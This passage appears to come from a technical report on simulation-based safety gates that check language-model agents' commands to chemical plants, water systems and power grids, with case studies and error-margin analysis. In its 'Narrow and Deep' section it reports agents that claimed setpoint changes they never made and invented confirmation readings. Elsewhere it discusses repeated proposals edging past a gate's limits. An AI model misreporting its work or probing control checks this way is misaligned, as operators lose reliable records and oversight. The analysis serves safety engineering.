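Two scenarios from the first protocol show how a permitted command can damage the plant. In one of them, S09, the reflux drum leaks. Without an agent, the drum's low-level interlock stops the plant at about minute 46. When the unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, the plant stopped at about minute 23.

The normal flows explain the difference. The leak removes 100 kilomoles an hour (a kilomole of acetone is about 58 kilograms). The level controller compensates by reducing the flow of product, which is normally 73 kilomoles an hour. If it cuts that flow to zero, the drum loses only about 27 kilomoles an hour. With a lower setpoint, the controller lets product keep flowing out, and the loss can approach 100. A range check would not catch this. The simulation check instead led to a lower feed rate and a higher temperature setpoint at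 the top of the column. The column then needed less liquid from the drum, and the level held until the leak ended.

In S06, the hydrogen vent gradually loses four-fifths of its capacity, so pressure builds in the reactor. Without an agent, the plant stopped at about minute 178, when too much liquid had collected at the bottom of the column. The unchecked agent and the one with a judge repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure setpoint. This avoided the original stop but upset the balance between reactor and column, and the reflux drum drained. Those two runs stopped at about minutes 237 and 246, roughly 50 and 60 minutes after the fault ended. With the simulation check, the plant kept running.

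The scored period in S06 ended at about minute 248. If the drum had taken a few minutes longer to drain, the second run would have counted as a success. A plant could therefore still be running at the end of its scenario without having recovered.

More information did not reliably prevent such mistakes. In a follow-up on six scenarios that had gone badly, Vyas and Mercangöz gave GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini an operating manual and descriptions of how the plant behaves. In several trials, both models still proposed sending more liquid from the drum to the column while the drum was draining.

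### Why no method won throughout

In many of the scenarios, the checks had little influence on whether the plant stopped. Two scenarios never stopped it, even without an agent. Seven others, with a leaking drum or a loss of condenser cooling, stopped it under most configurations. For the four cooling scenarios, a separate analysis tested a range of single commands from the same plant state. None kept the plant within its limits, though several commands together might have. These seven scenarios probably explain why seven appears so often in the table.

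The remaining eleven include several failures of a single pump, which an agent can usually fix by starting the standby pump. A capable agent does this with or without a check. A check helps most when the agent proposes harmful actions, and GPT-5 nano had more opportunities to do so when it could intervene every five minutes. This may be why simulation helped more under the first protocol, but the protocols differ in too many ways to be sure.

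The 30-minute horizon is another limit. In four scenarios, the unassisted plant runs for more than an hour after the fault before it stops. A rollout that begins soon after the fault doesn't reach that stop, so the ranking depends on its weaker criteria.

Adding simulation to the admissibility rules increased the number of stops in three of the five rows and reduced it in one. This may be because the combination, unlike the ranking, rejects commands that only delay a stop. A delay can prevent the stop altogether if the fault ends in time.

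The rules also have gaps because they do not predict what a command will do. In an offline test by Vyas and Mercangöz, a program deliberately made inadmissible proposals in all 20 scenarios. The rules blocked 12 and missed the other eight. They can also block a useful command because its record is incomplete. Many rejections in the main runs were for missing or out-of-order procedural steps, or for evidence that was not in the trusted record.

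The rules helped Llama 3.2 3B most. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the model sent no command without the rules, but with them it started a standby pump within two and a half minutes. Filling in a structured record and receiving specific feedback may have guided it to a usable command, so the benefit may not have come from blocking anything. The planning method also differed between configurations, so the results cannot separate these effects.

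### A perfect simulator and a stopped clock

In OperAItor, the gate's simulator is an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its true state and every active fault. A real gate would have to estimate the state from sensors and might not detect that a valve was stuck. The result of five stops instead of nine therefore reflects simulation under ideal conditions.

Vyas and Mercangöz also paused the plant while the agent and the gate worked, so the delay discussed earlier could not affect their results. When the reflux pump fails, the unassisted plant stops after about 414 seconds. With Mistral 7B and the simulation check, an average decision took 405 seconds, so a running plant would have been close to stopping when the command arrived. Under the same protocol, GPT-5 nano took 118 seconds with the simulation check, 28 with the rules and 8 with no check. Simulation took up about 80% of that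 118 seconds.

Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, so chance could explain some of the differences. A fall from nine stops to five means the outcome changed in at least four scenarios. Even if all four changes were improvements, four changes with even odds of going either way would all go the same way one time in eight. The fall from 13 to 7 for Llama 3.2 3B is stronger evidence, because six such changes would all go the same way only one time in 32.

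All four models that proposed commands are small and far weaker than the strongest models available when the study appeared in November 2026. A stronger model might propose fewer harmful commands, leaving the gate fewer to block, or it might attempt more complicated plans that are harder to check. OperAItor did not test either possibility.

### A learned forecaster instead of a plant model

Many water works have years of sensor data but no detailed model of the plant. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) instead used Google's TimesFM, a forecaster trained on a large collection of many kinds of time series, as the simulator. The researchers tested it on recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working treatment plant built for security research, and did not retrain it for that plant.

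TimesFM takes the last 720 readings of a tank's level and predicts the next 24. If the prediction goes above 1,000 millimetres, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration. The gate estimates the effect of each by subtracting a straight-line drain from the forecast:

```
level at step t = forecast level at t − rate × min(t + 1, duration)
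```

It then chooses the proposal with the lowest predicted peak, provided this is lower than doing nothing. The whole decision takes about two seconds.

In 15 trials, the researchers altered the recorded levels to imitate attacks, with a sudden rise, a slow drift or noise. They compared TimesFM with two other kinds of neural network, known as LSTM and TCN, and report that the system prevented five breaches with TimesFM, four with LSTM and two with TCN. The number of predicted breaches changes the picture:

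| Forecaster | Trials predicted to exceed 1,000 mm | Predicted peak brought below 1,000 mm |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 8 | 5 |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 |
| TCN | 6 | 2 |

The trials scored each system using its own forecast and never applied the drain to a plant. On that basis, LSTM prevented every breach it predicted, and TimesFM has the highest count partly because it predicted more breaches. In the tenth trial, TimesFM predicted a peak of 1,119 millimetres, LSTM 957 and TCN 963. These forecasts cannot all be right, and the trials do not establish which was. A forecaster that raised false alarms and then predicted that draining would work could score well.

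The drain formula is also unrealistic. Gopali and colleagues allow rates of up to 60 millimetres per step. The dataset has 14,996 readings from about four hours, or roughly one a second. If the trials use the same spacing, the fastest permitted drain would lower the water level by a metre in 17 seconds. The gate would not detect this because it takes the drain rate from the proposal instead of calculating it from the size of the valve. The researchers acknowledge that the formula leaves out changes in inflow and other physical effects, and suggest replacing it with a calibrated simulator.

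The gate rejected 16 of the 24 proposals because it chose one of three in each active trial and always rejected the other two. The rejection count is therefore a poor measure of how many proposals were dangerous.

### Water networks

*WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used simulation at an earlier stage, to train a controller for the pumps and valves of a water distribution network. A language model reads descriptions of local events, such as a sports match or a dining promotion, and predicts how much water each area will use. The controller, a separate machine-learning program, uses these predictions and the current pressures to set the pumps and valves. The researchers trained it on EPANET, a widely used simulator of water networks, and penalised it for letting pressures go outside their limits.

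The system was tested on a standard 97-node EPANET network with pressure limits of 20 and 100 pounds per square inch (about 1.4 and 6.9 bar).

| Controller | Too low | Too high | Energy per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules supplied with EPANET | 3.09% | 93.49% | 30.01 MWh |
| Machine learning alone | 17.73% | 19.56% | 2.96 MWh |
| WaterAdmin with six-hour predictions | 14.95% | 7.57% | 0.85 MWh |

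WaterAdmin used far less energy than the fixed rules and kept pressures closer to their target. But the fixed rules were a weak comparison, since they broke the upper pressure limit 93% of the time. WaterAdmin broke the lower limit, which is meant to ensure that consumers get enough water, almost five times as often as the fixed rules did.

Training with a penalty makes violations less common but does not rule them out. Wen and colleagues do not simulate each command again before release. They already have an EPANET model, so adding a gate that does this would be a natural next step. The gate would need a good fallback, because falling back to the fixed rules would often replace low pressure with high pressure.

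### A real plant with fixed limits

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on a real air-handling plant in South Korea. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber, using commercial equipment of the kind found in industrial dry rooms. A safety layer checked every command but did not simulate it. It checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in range, and whether a person had changed anything recently. It also limited the size of each step, the total change, and how soon another change could follow. After writing a value, the layer read it back and recorded the result.

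In eight runs, the agents had to raise the dew point, a measure of moisture, of the air leaving the chamber. In the other six, they had to raise the chamber temperature by 0.6 °C. They reached the target range in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the temperature runs succeeded in about an hour. Both unsuccessful runs started after other users' experiments had warmed the chamber. In one, the agent sent no command for three hours. In the other, the layer rejected five commands in a row and the run ended early.

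The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one would have changed the setpoint too much in a single step. Nobody had told the agents which setpoint they could use or what its limits were, and they learned both from the refusals, so they were not trying to get around the rules.

Fixed limits suited these tasks because each run allowed changes to only one setpoint, within a narrow range, on a plant that responds slowly. The chamber temperature rises by less than 0.2 °C for each degree of change in the supply-air setpoint and takes hours to settle. The limits also ruled out potentially useful commands. Eleven of the 25 refused commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint. A simulation could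 have tested the two changes together. The study does not include runs without the layer, so nobody knows whether any of the refused commands would have caused harm.

The agents' reports were less reliable than their control. In at least four of the 14 runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one temperature run, the agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with invented confirmation readings. It twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant. Joo and Kim conclude that the safety layer's log, not the agent's account, should be the record of what happened.

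## How wrong can the simulator be before unsafe commands get through?

The 25-minute pump stop passes with a predicted robustness of only +0.10 metres. If consumers draw 5.6% more water than the simulator assumes, the extra five cubic metres drawn over the half hour reduces that margin to zero. If they draw 10% more, the level falls to 1.95 metres after 25 minutes and 1.92 after 30, so the gate has released an unsafe command.

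The accuracy a simulator needs depends on how close the released commands come to the safety limits and on what kind of error the simulator makes, so no single figure applies to all cases.

### Four kinds of error

A simulator can start from the wrong state, use a wrong value for something it models, leave out part of the physics, or assume that broken equipment works. The table gives an example of each for the 25-minute stop. In every case, the simulator predicts 2.10 metres at both minute 30 and minute 60.

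| Error | The simulator assumes | In the real plant | Level at minute 30 | Level at minute 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong starting state | The level is 3.00 m | It is 2.82 m | 1.92 m | 1.92 m |
| Wrong parameter | Consumption is 0.050 | It is 0.055 | 1.92 m | 1.74 m |
| Missing physics | The pump restarts instantly | It needs five minutes | 1.92 m | 1.92 m |
| Unknown fault | The pump restarts | It has broken down | 1.92 m | 0.84 m |

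An engineer who saw only the level at minute 30 could not tell these errors apart, but each needs a different remedy. A second level sensor would reveal the wrong starting state, and recent flow records would correct the consumption estimate. Fixing the missing delay means changing the model. The broken pump requires a diagnosis, and no safety margin is large enough to cover it, because the level keeps falling until someone finds another source of water.

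### Deriving the margin

Let e₀ be the largest possible gap between the simulated and real levels at the start, and w the largest possible error in how fast the simulated level changes. Each minute can add at most w to the gap, so after t minutes:

```
gap(t) ≤ e₀ + w × t
```

An extra 10% of consumption is 0.005 cubic metres per second, or 0.3 cubic metres per minute. Over the tank's 50 square metres, that changes the level by 0.006 metres per minute. If the starting level is exact, the gap after 30 minutes is at most 30 × 0.006 = 0.18 metres.

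The real robustness is lower than the predicted robustness by at most the gap. A gate that requires a predicted robustness of at least 0.18 metres therefore never releases a command that breaks the rule, as long as consumption is at most 10% above the modelled value. It blocks the 25-minute stop, which has a predicted robustness of only 0.10 metres, and releases a 22-minute stop, which has 0.21 metres. If the level sensor could also read a centimetre too high, the gate would have to require 0.19 metres.

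The gap grows in a straight line here because the tank drains at the same rate whatever its level. In many plants, an error in the state also changes what happens next. For example, a reactor that is slightly hotter than the simulator assumes may react faster and release more heat, which makes it hotter still. Let L describe how quickly two runs of the same model drift apart, as a fraction of the gap between them per minute. The gap then grows by up to w each minute because the model is wrong, and by up to L times the present gap because the two states differ. Adding up this growth gives a standard bound, known as Grönwall's inequality:

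```
gap(t) ≤ e₀ × exp(L × t) + (w / L) × (exp(L × t) − 1)
```

The formula contains an exponential because existing error grows in proportion to its size, as in compound interest. When L is close to zero, the formula becomes the straight line above. When L is negative, runs of the model converge and old errors fade. A tank that drains by gravity behaves this way, because a fuller tank empties faster.

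The next table uses the same rate error, w = 0.006 per minute, and a perfect starting state for three kinds of plant.

| Plant | Gap after 10 minutes | After 30 minutes | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fade (L = −0.1) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Errors add up (L = 0) | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Errors feed themselves (L = 0.1) | 0.10 | 1.15 | 24 |

With L = 0.1, an error of 0.1 °C in a reactor's starting temperature could grow to 2 °C in half an hour and 40 °C in an hour. This bound is a worst case, and a real reactor would eventually run short of ingredients. But to guarantee safety, the gate must use a safety margin as large as the bound, and it would then reject almost every command.

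This limits how far ahead a gate can usefully simulate. A longer horizon reveals later hazards, but the margin it needs may grow faster than the benefit. For plants in which errors compound, it is usually better to run a short rollout that ends in a known safe state, then start another from fresh measurements, which reset the gap to e₀.

Establishing w is harder than the arithmetic. An engineer who has never seen consumption more than 10% above the forecast may not have watched long enough to see it go higher.

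### TwinGridShield with the wrong data

Rafy is one of the few researchers who have measured how a gate's false acceptances rise as its model gets worse. The 14-bus test network has five generators and 20 lines. The standard version has no line ratings suited to this experiment, so Rafy set each line's rating to 35% above its normal flow or 25 megawatts, whichever was higher.

In the main experiment, the gate scored perfectly across 500 attack trials, in which the program that judged its decisions used the same model. Rafy then ran a separate experiment with 1,000 proposals, in which the gate kept its original data while the judging program used altered data. In one version, the real load at each bus differed from the gate's figure by a random amount, up to a stated percentage in either direction. In the other, every line's real rating was lower than the gate's figure by the full stated percentage.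 The table gives the share of unsafe commands that the gate released.

| Size of error | Loads wrong at random | All ratings too high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Rafy excluded trials in which the grid already broke a rule before the command. At the 20% error level, this removed 46 trials with wrong loads and 159 with wrong ratings. When the ratings were 20% too high, the grid was therefore already outside its true limits in about one trial in six, and the gate's model would have shown no violation.

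The gate never refused a safe command in either version. The overstated ratings could only make it too lenient, because any line that exceeds the rating in the gate's model also exceeds the lower real one. Line ratings also matter more than most other data in this network. In the main experiment, 330 of the gate's 461 refusals were for overloaded lines.

### Why a shared error is worse than scattered ones

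Suppose a line supplies ten equal loads and the gate predicts that a command will bring the line to 85% of its rating. If the prediction for each load is wrong by a random amount of up to 20%, the high and low errors mostly cancel out. The total typically differs from the prediction by 3.7% (one standard deviation). The line would be overloaded only if the total were 17.6% higher than predicted, which is almost five standard deviations and practically never happens.

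If the line's real rating is 20% lower than its modelled rating, a command that loads it to 85% of the modelled rating will load it to 85 / 0.8 = 106% of the real one every time. The simulator falsely accepts any command that brings such a line to between 80% and 100% of its modelled rating.

The same applies over time. In the earlier sampling example, consumption that varied every five minutes rarely broke the tank rule, while consumption that stayed high for the whole half hour often did.

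Rafy's comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because the ratings were always wrong in the dangerous direction, while the random errors made the grid safer about as often as they made it more dangerous. A third experiment, with every load 20% higher than the gate's figure, would show how much of the difference comes from direction. In Rafy's simplified power-flow model, flows are proportional to the loads if generation rises to match, so these load errors would be about as harmful as ratings 17% too high.

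Shared errors are common. A wrong assumption about air temperature affects the safe rating of every overhead line in a region, and a hot afternoon raises consumption in every street. Averaging more sensors or running more simulations does not help if they all contain the same mistake.

### Repeated attempts

Rafy's error rates make it possible to estimate how much risk each new proposal after a refusal adds. If each unsafe proposal has a probability p of passing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n proposals passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For four attempts at Rafy's highest error rates:

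```
loads wrong by up to 20%:    1 − (1 − 0.0563)⁴ = 21%
ratings 20% too high:        1 − (1 − 0.3009)⁴ = 76%
```

At the lower rate, 12 attempts are enough to give an unsafe command an even chance of getting through. To keep the overall risk below 5% over four attempts, the chance of passing on each attempt would have to be below about 1.3%.

Real attempts are not independent, and this can make the risk smaller or larger. Resending a command while the plant is in the same state gains nothing, because a deterministic gate returns the same result. But an agent that learns that "line 7 would reach 104% of its rating" will probably ask for slightly less next time, even if it has no bad intentions. Its later proposals then end up just inside the modelled limits, where a modest error is most likely to make them unsafe.

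Besides capping the number of attempts, designers could raise the required margin after each refusal so that an agent cannot approach the limit in small steps.

### A reservoir that was fuller than its sensors indicated

The failure of the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri shows how a wrong starting state can make a deliberate safety margin ineffective. The plant's owner, AmerenUE, pumped water to a mountaintop reservoir when electricity was cheap and released it through turbines when demand was high. The reservoir had no spillway, so only its level controls could prevent it from overflowing. The plant had no simulation gate, but a gate would have relied on the same level readings.

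On the morning of 14 December 2005, operators stopped the last pump when the sensors showed the water one metre below the lowest point of the wall. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, estimate that the water was actually about 20 centimetres above that point. The overflow eroded the embankment until it broke, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. The flood destroyed a park superintendent's house and badly damaged the park and its campground, according to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission staff's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006).

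The sensors measured water pressure from inside plastic pipes along the reservoir wall. When AmerenUE installed a new waterproof liner in 2004, it did not bolt the pipes down, because the bolts would have pierced the liner. The flow from the pumps gradually pushed the pipes out of line and pulled the sensors upwards. The sensors then had less water above them, so they indicated a water level lower than the true one. The controls used the average of the two sensors in service, but both could rise with the moving pipes, so averaging did not remove the error.

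AmerenUE's staff knew about part of the problem and responded sensibly to it. On 27 September they saw water within ten centimetres of the top of the wall and added 12 centimetres to the readings. In early October they noticed that the pipes had moved, and lowered the pumps' shut-off level by 61 centimetres. But by December the error in the readings was about 1.2 metres.

Hendron and colleagues describe two signs that a live comparison could have caught:

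- On 13 December, a pressure gauge in the power plant indicated a level 1.28 metres higher than the reservoir sensors did, both just after the reservoir was full and again after operators had drawn it down and held it steady. This gauge was less precise and worked only while the water was still, but the gap was far too large to ignore.
- That evening, the sensor reading stayed flat for 12 minutes while two pumps were running. The water should have risen by about 61 centimetres. The most likely explanation is that the sensors were rising as fast as the water.

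The backup did not help either. Two electrical probes near the top of the wall were supposed to detect water and stop the pumps. Someone had raised them above the lowest section of the wall, which had settled over the years, so water could overflow there before it reached both probes. A software change also required both probes to be wet before the pumps would stop, where one had been enough before. FERC notes that this removed a layer of redundancy.

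### Pressure surges in water pipes

A simulator can predict tank levels perfectly and still miss a burst pipe. Most water utilities use steady-state simulators, which calculate balanced pressures and flows for the current demand and pump settings, update the tank levels, and repeat for the next time step. EPANET, the simulator behind WaterAdmin, works this way. Taha and Kazma (2026), in *Stability and Controllability Margins of Water Network Hydraulics*, point out that such programs leave out the inertia of the water in the pipes, so they cannot show how pressures and flows recover after a sudden change such as a pump failure.

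There are three levels of detail to choose from:

| Model | What it includes | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Steady-state | Balanced flows and slowly changing tank levels | Pump schedules, tank levels over minutes or hours |
| Rigid water column | Also the inertia of the water in each pipe | Gradual valve movements, recovery after a pump stops |
| Full transient | Also the compressibility of water and the stretching of pipe walls | Valves that slam shut, pressure waves (water hammer) |

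Taha and Kazma use the middle one. In their model, a difference in pressure accelerates the water in a pipe, and a longer pipe responds more slowly. On standard test networks, its results closely match EPANET's, but the model leaves out pressure waves.

Suppose water flows at one metre per second through a two-kilometre pipe, and an operator closes the valve at the far end. Pressure waves travel through water pipes at roughly 1,000 metres per second, so a wave takes about four seconds to reach the other end and return. If the valve closes faster than that, the pressure at the valve rises by the density of water times the wave speed times the change in flow speed:

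```
1,000 kg/m³ × 1,000 m/s × 1 m/s = 1,000,000 pascals = 10 bar
```

If the valve closes steadily over a minute, the water's inertia adds only about 0.3 bar. A steady-state simulator gives the same answer for both commands because it calculates only the settled pressures.

A simulator that leaves out pressure surges can still check a rule about the tank level. For a rule about pipe pressure, however, a surge is the event that would break the rule, and a margin based on the simulator's past errors in steady conditions would be much too small. A utility does not necessarily need a full transient model in its gate, because engineers can run one in advance to find a safe closing time for each valve. The gate can then refuse any command to close a valve faster than that.

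### Solar plants that did not behave like their models

Grid simulators have a similar gap for the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a short circuit on a transmission line. The grid's protection cleared it normally, but about 1,200 megawatts of solar generation was lost. NERC found that inverters caused about 700 megawatts of this loss by disconnecting when they calculated a frequency below 57 hertz from a briefly distorted voltage wave. The grid's actual frequency stayed close to 60 hertz.

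Large grid simulations usually track only the size and timing of each voltage wave, not its exact shape. They therefore omit the distortion that caused the inverters to disconnect, and so don't show the disconnection. After similar events near Odessa, Texas, in 2021 and 2022, NERC again found that models of solar plants did not reproduce how the plants had behaved.

Inverter behaviour depends largely on software and settings, which a manufacturer or plant owner can change without telling the grid operator. So a gate that checks switching commands may be using an outdated model of the generators, even if its model of the lines is excellent.

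### The Iberian blackout

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, it was the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind. The expert panel that investigated it found many interacting causes, several of which are relevant to what a simulator would need to include.

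The central problem was voltage. Many generators in Spain were absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that moves back and forth without doing any work. Absorbing it holds the voltage down. When a generator disconnected because of high voltage, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

The grid began to oscillate about half an hour before the collapse. Operators in Spain and France responded by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, concludes that these actions damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. A gate that checked each command against the limits for the main grid would probably have released them all.

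The first large disconnection would have been just as hard to predict from those limits. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the final report's finding that the 400-kilovolt grid was at 417.9 kilovolts just before a transformer near Granada disconnected. The usual European upper limit is 420, and Spain allowed up to 435. But overvoltage relays often measure the voltage inside a power plant or on the far side of a transformer, where it can be too high while the main grid is within its limits. The plants behind the Granada transformer were supplying 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, and the grid lost both.

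A simulator could include those relays only if it had their correct settings. According to ENTSO-E, many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and some did so without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Rooftop solar systems also disconnected, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them.

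The Spanish transmission grid operator's own calculations had a related weakness. Red Eléctrica (2025) states that it planned the day on the assumption that all generators would meet their legal obligations, and it blames those that did not. Legal obligations are a poor basis for a simulator, which has to predict what the equipment will actually do. The panel also found that some conventional generators did not provide the required reactive power often enough and faced no financial consequences for this.

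Timing was another difficulty. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from a US research institute, counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. Control rooms typically rerun their automatic security checks every five or ten minutes, or when an event or operator triggers them, so the results can be out of date when switching is rapid. The review's sponsors, the Spanish electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa, own power plants and so have an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator's role. EPRI also notes that the published reports do not document which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed, so the blackout is not evidence that a simulation check failed.

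A gate in the control room could not have stopped the final minute in any case, because the loss of reactive power absorption did not result from a switching command that it could have refused. In the 48 seconds from 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. They operated at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power fell in proportion. Albustami and Taha calculate that, at a typical ratio, this removed about 100 megavars of absorption.

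Simulation was more useful after the blackout. Power Magazine reports that the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the collapse. The simulations also contradicted a popular explanation that the grid had too few heavy spinning generators. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that the Iberian grid would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe "even with significantly higher inertia values".

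Even this reconstruction has gaps. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not determine why some generators disconnected, because their owners had no fault recordings. Some events happened too close together to put in order, and others happened in parts of the grid that operators could not fully observe. If 49 experts could not recover these facts in ten months, a gate will not have them in the second before a switching command. The panel recommends a standard procedure for saving a shared model of the grid immediately after a major event.

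Albustami and Taha propose a check for this type of failure. For each possible event or command, it calculates the voltage at each relay's measurement point over the time the relay takes to act, and predicts which plants will disconnect next. If the settings or measurements for a plant are missing, the method uses upper and lower bounds, and reports when these are too wide to support a conclusion. The gate can then return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail, along with a list of the data worth collecting.

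In tests on four standard networks and a 2,000-bus model, the method flagged every event that caused further disconnections within that time, and no plant it declared safe then disconnected. The tests compared the method with more detailed simulations, as in most of the power-grid studies described earlier, including that of Mashima and colleagues. The tests do not show what would happen if the detailed model were also wrong.

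### Comparing predictions with measurements

A gate makes a forecast for every command it releases, so it can check afterwards whether the forecast was right. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, links this check to a safety proof. Engineers first prove that a controller is safe for a mathematical model of the plant. ModelPlex then uses the model to derive a condition on each pair of successive measurements. The condition is true only if the model allows the plant to move from the first to the second. Software tests this condition while the plant runs, and as long as it holds, the safety proof applies to the real plant. If it fails, the plant has done something that the model rules out, and a fallback takes over.

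Suppose the tank model allows consumption between 0.045 and 0.055 cubic metres per second. With one pump off, the level must fall by 0.030 to 0.042 metres each minute. If each sensor reading can be wrong by up to 1 centimetre, the difference between two readings can be wrong by up to 2 centimetres, so the test has to accept a measured fall of 0.010 to 0.062 metres.

This makes small errors slow to detect. If consumption is 0.0575, the level falls by 0.045 metres per minute, which passes a one-minute comparison. The difference exceeds the sensor error only when the software compares readings seven minutes apart. By then the level is 2.69 metres, and about 13 minutes remain before the pump has to restart, so the warning comes in time. With a circuit breaker, a seven-minute delay would mean that the warning came after the damage.

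The comparison also depends on the sensors. It would have caught the flat reading at Taum Sauk, because any model of the reservoir would show the level rising while two pumps filled it, but it could easily have missed a pipe that moved by a millimetre a day. Comparing the reservoir sensors with the gauge in the power plant would have caught both problems.

Engineers use conformance testing to find such errors before the gate relies on the simulator. They give the plant and the simulator the same sequence of commands and measure how much the results differ. A common criterion has two tolerances, one for differences in value and one for differences in timing. For example, each simulated level might have to be within five centimetres of a level measured at most one minute earlier or later. Without the timing tolerance, a pump that starts 20 seconds late could cause a brief but large error and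 make the simulator fail a test it should pass.

Engineers can then base the safety margin on the measured differences between the simulator and the plant. However, they are reluctant to test a real plant near its limits. They can safely stop a pump for ten minutes at night to measure how fast the tank drains, but that test doesn't show whether the pump restarts reliably after a long stop on a hot day. As a result, they have the fewest measurements for the conditions in which the simulator most needs to be accurate.

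### Recalibration and false refusals

When predictions and measurements disagree, the gate can adjust its model. For example, if the tank has drained 17% faster than predicted all morning, the gate can raise the modelled consumption from 0.050 to 0.055 and return to a small margin. This is less cautious than keeping a permanently large margin, because the gate allows for high consumption only when consumption is high.

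Recalibration can hide a fault by adjusting the model to fit it. A leak, for example, looks the same as higher consumption until somebody compares the tank with the customers' meters. At Taum Sauk, staff corrected the readings by 12 centimetres as if the error were constant, but it was growing, so the readings looked right only for a while. An automatic system should therefore limit how far it can adjust each value and call an engineer when it reaches the limit. A learned forecaster such as TimesFM may have no single physical value to correct, which makes this kind of mistake harder to notice.

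The drawback of margins is more predictable. With a perfect forecast, the pump could safely stop for almost 28 minutes. The table shows the longest stop the gate releases when it allows for higher consumption than the simulator assumes.

| Extra consumption allowed for | Margin | Longest permitted stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 27.8 minutes |
| 5% | 0.09 m | 25.3 minutes |
| 10% | 0.18 m | 22.8 minutes |
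| 20% | 0.36 m | 17.8 minutes |

When consumption matches the forecast, every refusal of a stop between 22.8 and 27.8 minutes is false. Such refusals may waste a little electricity at the tank, but a 20% margin on every line rating in a grid would leave a fifth of the network's capacity unused, and operators would soon ask for a way around the gate. Rafy suggests margins on line ratings and checks on the age of measurements, and says grid operators should decide how to balance false acceptances against false refusals. He did not test how many safe commands such margins would block.

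In an emergency, a large margin may also block the command that would have helped. The comparison with doing nothing, described earlier, reduces this problem because both runs use the same wrong consumption figure, so most of the error cancels when they are compared. The simulator may predict a final tank level that is 18 centimetres too high and still correctly predict that starting another pump is better than waiting.

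## How can engineers tell whether the list of rules is complete?

Suppose the simulator is perfect, but the tank's only rule is that the water level must stay at or above two metres for the next half hour. The gate will then release a command that floods the pump house, because no rule forbids flooding. The table lists four kinds of harm that this rule allows, and a rule against each. In the table, p is the pressure in bar at the most distant tap, and "age" is the average number of hours the water has spent in the tank.

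| Harm | A command that passes | Missing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow | Start an extra pump when the tank is nearly full | G[0,30] (h ≤ 4.5) |
| Stagnant water | Shut off the tank and pump straight to the town | G[0,30] (age ≤ 72) |
| Low pressure at a distant tap | Partly close the valve that feeds that district | G[0,30] (p ≥ 1.4) |
| Worn-out pump | Stop and restart the pump every minute | After each start, G[0,10] (pump on); after each stop, G[0,5] (pump off) |

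A simulator that calculates only the tank's level can't check the rules for water age and pressure. Checking the age rule also requires simulating much further ahead. If the water is five hours old when someone proposes shutting off the tank, it will be only five and a half hours old at the end of a 30-minute simulation, so the command passes. The water reaches 72 hours almost three days later, when there may be no command for the gate to block.

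The list of rules is complete if no run that satisfies every rule causes harm. A gate can check whether a run satisfies the rules, but nobody has a full description of the runs that cause harm. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge this limit in OperAItor's rule-based checks, which establish "compliance with an encoded action policy, not correctness of the policy itself".

Engineers get their rules from hazard analysis, operating data and written documents, and each of these leaves different gaps.

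### From hazards to rules

Process engineers usually look for hazards with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through the plant section by section and combines guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", with quantities such as flow and pressure. For each combination, the team works out what could cause it, what would follow and what protects against it. Part of the record for the tank might be:

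| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| More level | Someone leaves an extra pump running | Overflow | Level at or below 4.5 m |
| No flow through the tank | Both tank valves are shut | Stagnant water | Age at or below 72 hours |
| Less pressure in the main | A valve is partly shut | Dry taps | At least 1.4 bar at the farthest tap |
| More pressure in the main | A pump runs at full speed at night | Burst pipe | At most 6.9 bar at the pump |
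| Reverse flow | A sudden large demand lowers the pressure | Dirty water enters from a customer's pipes | No flow back from any customer |

The last two hazards were not in the first table. Working through the guide words makes the team consider combinations nobody had thought of.

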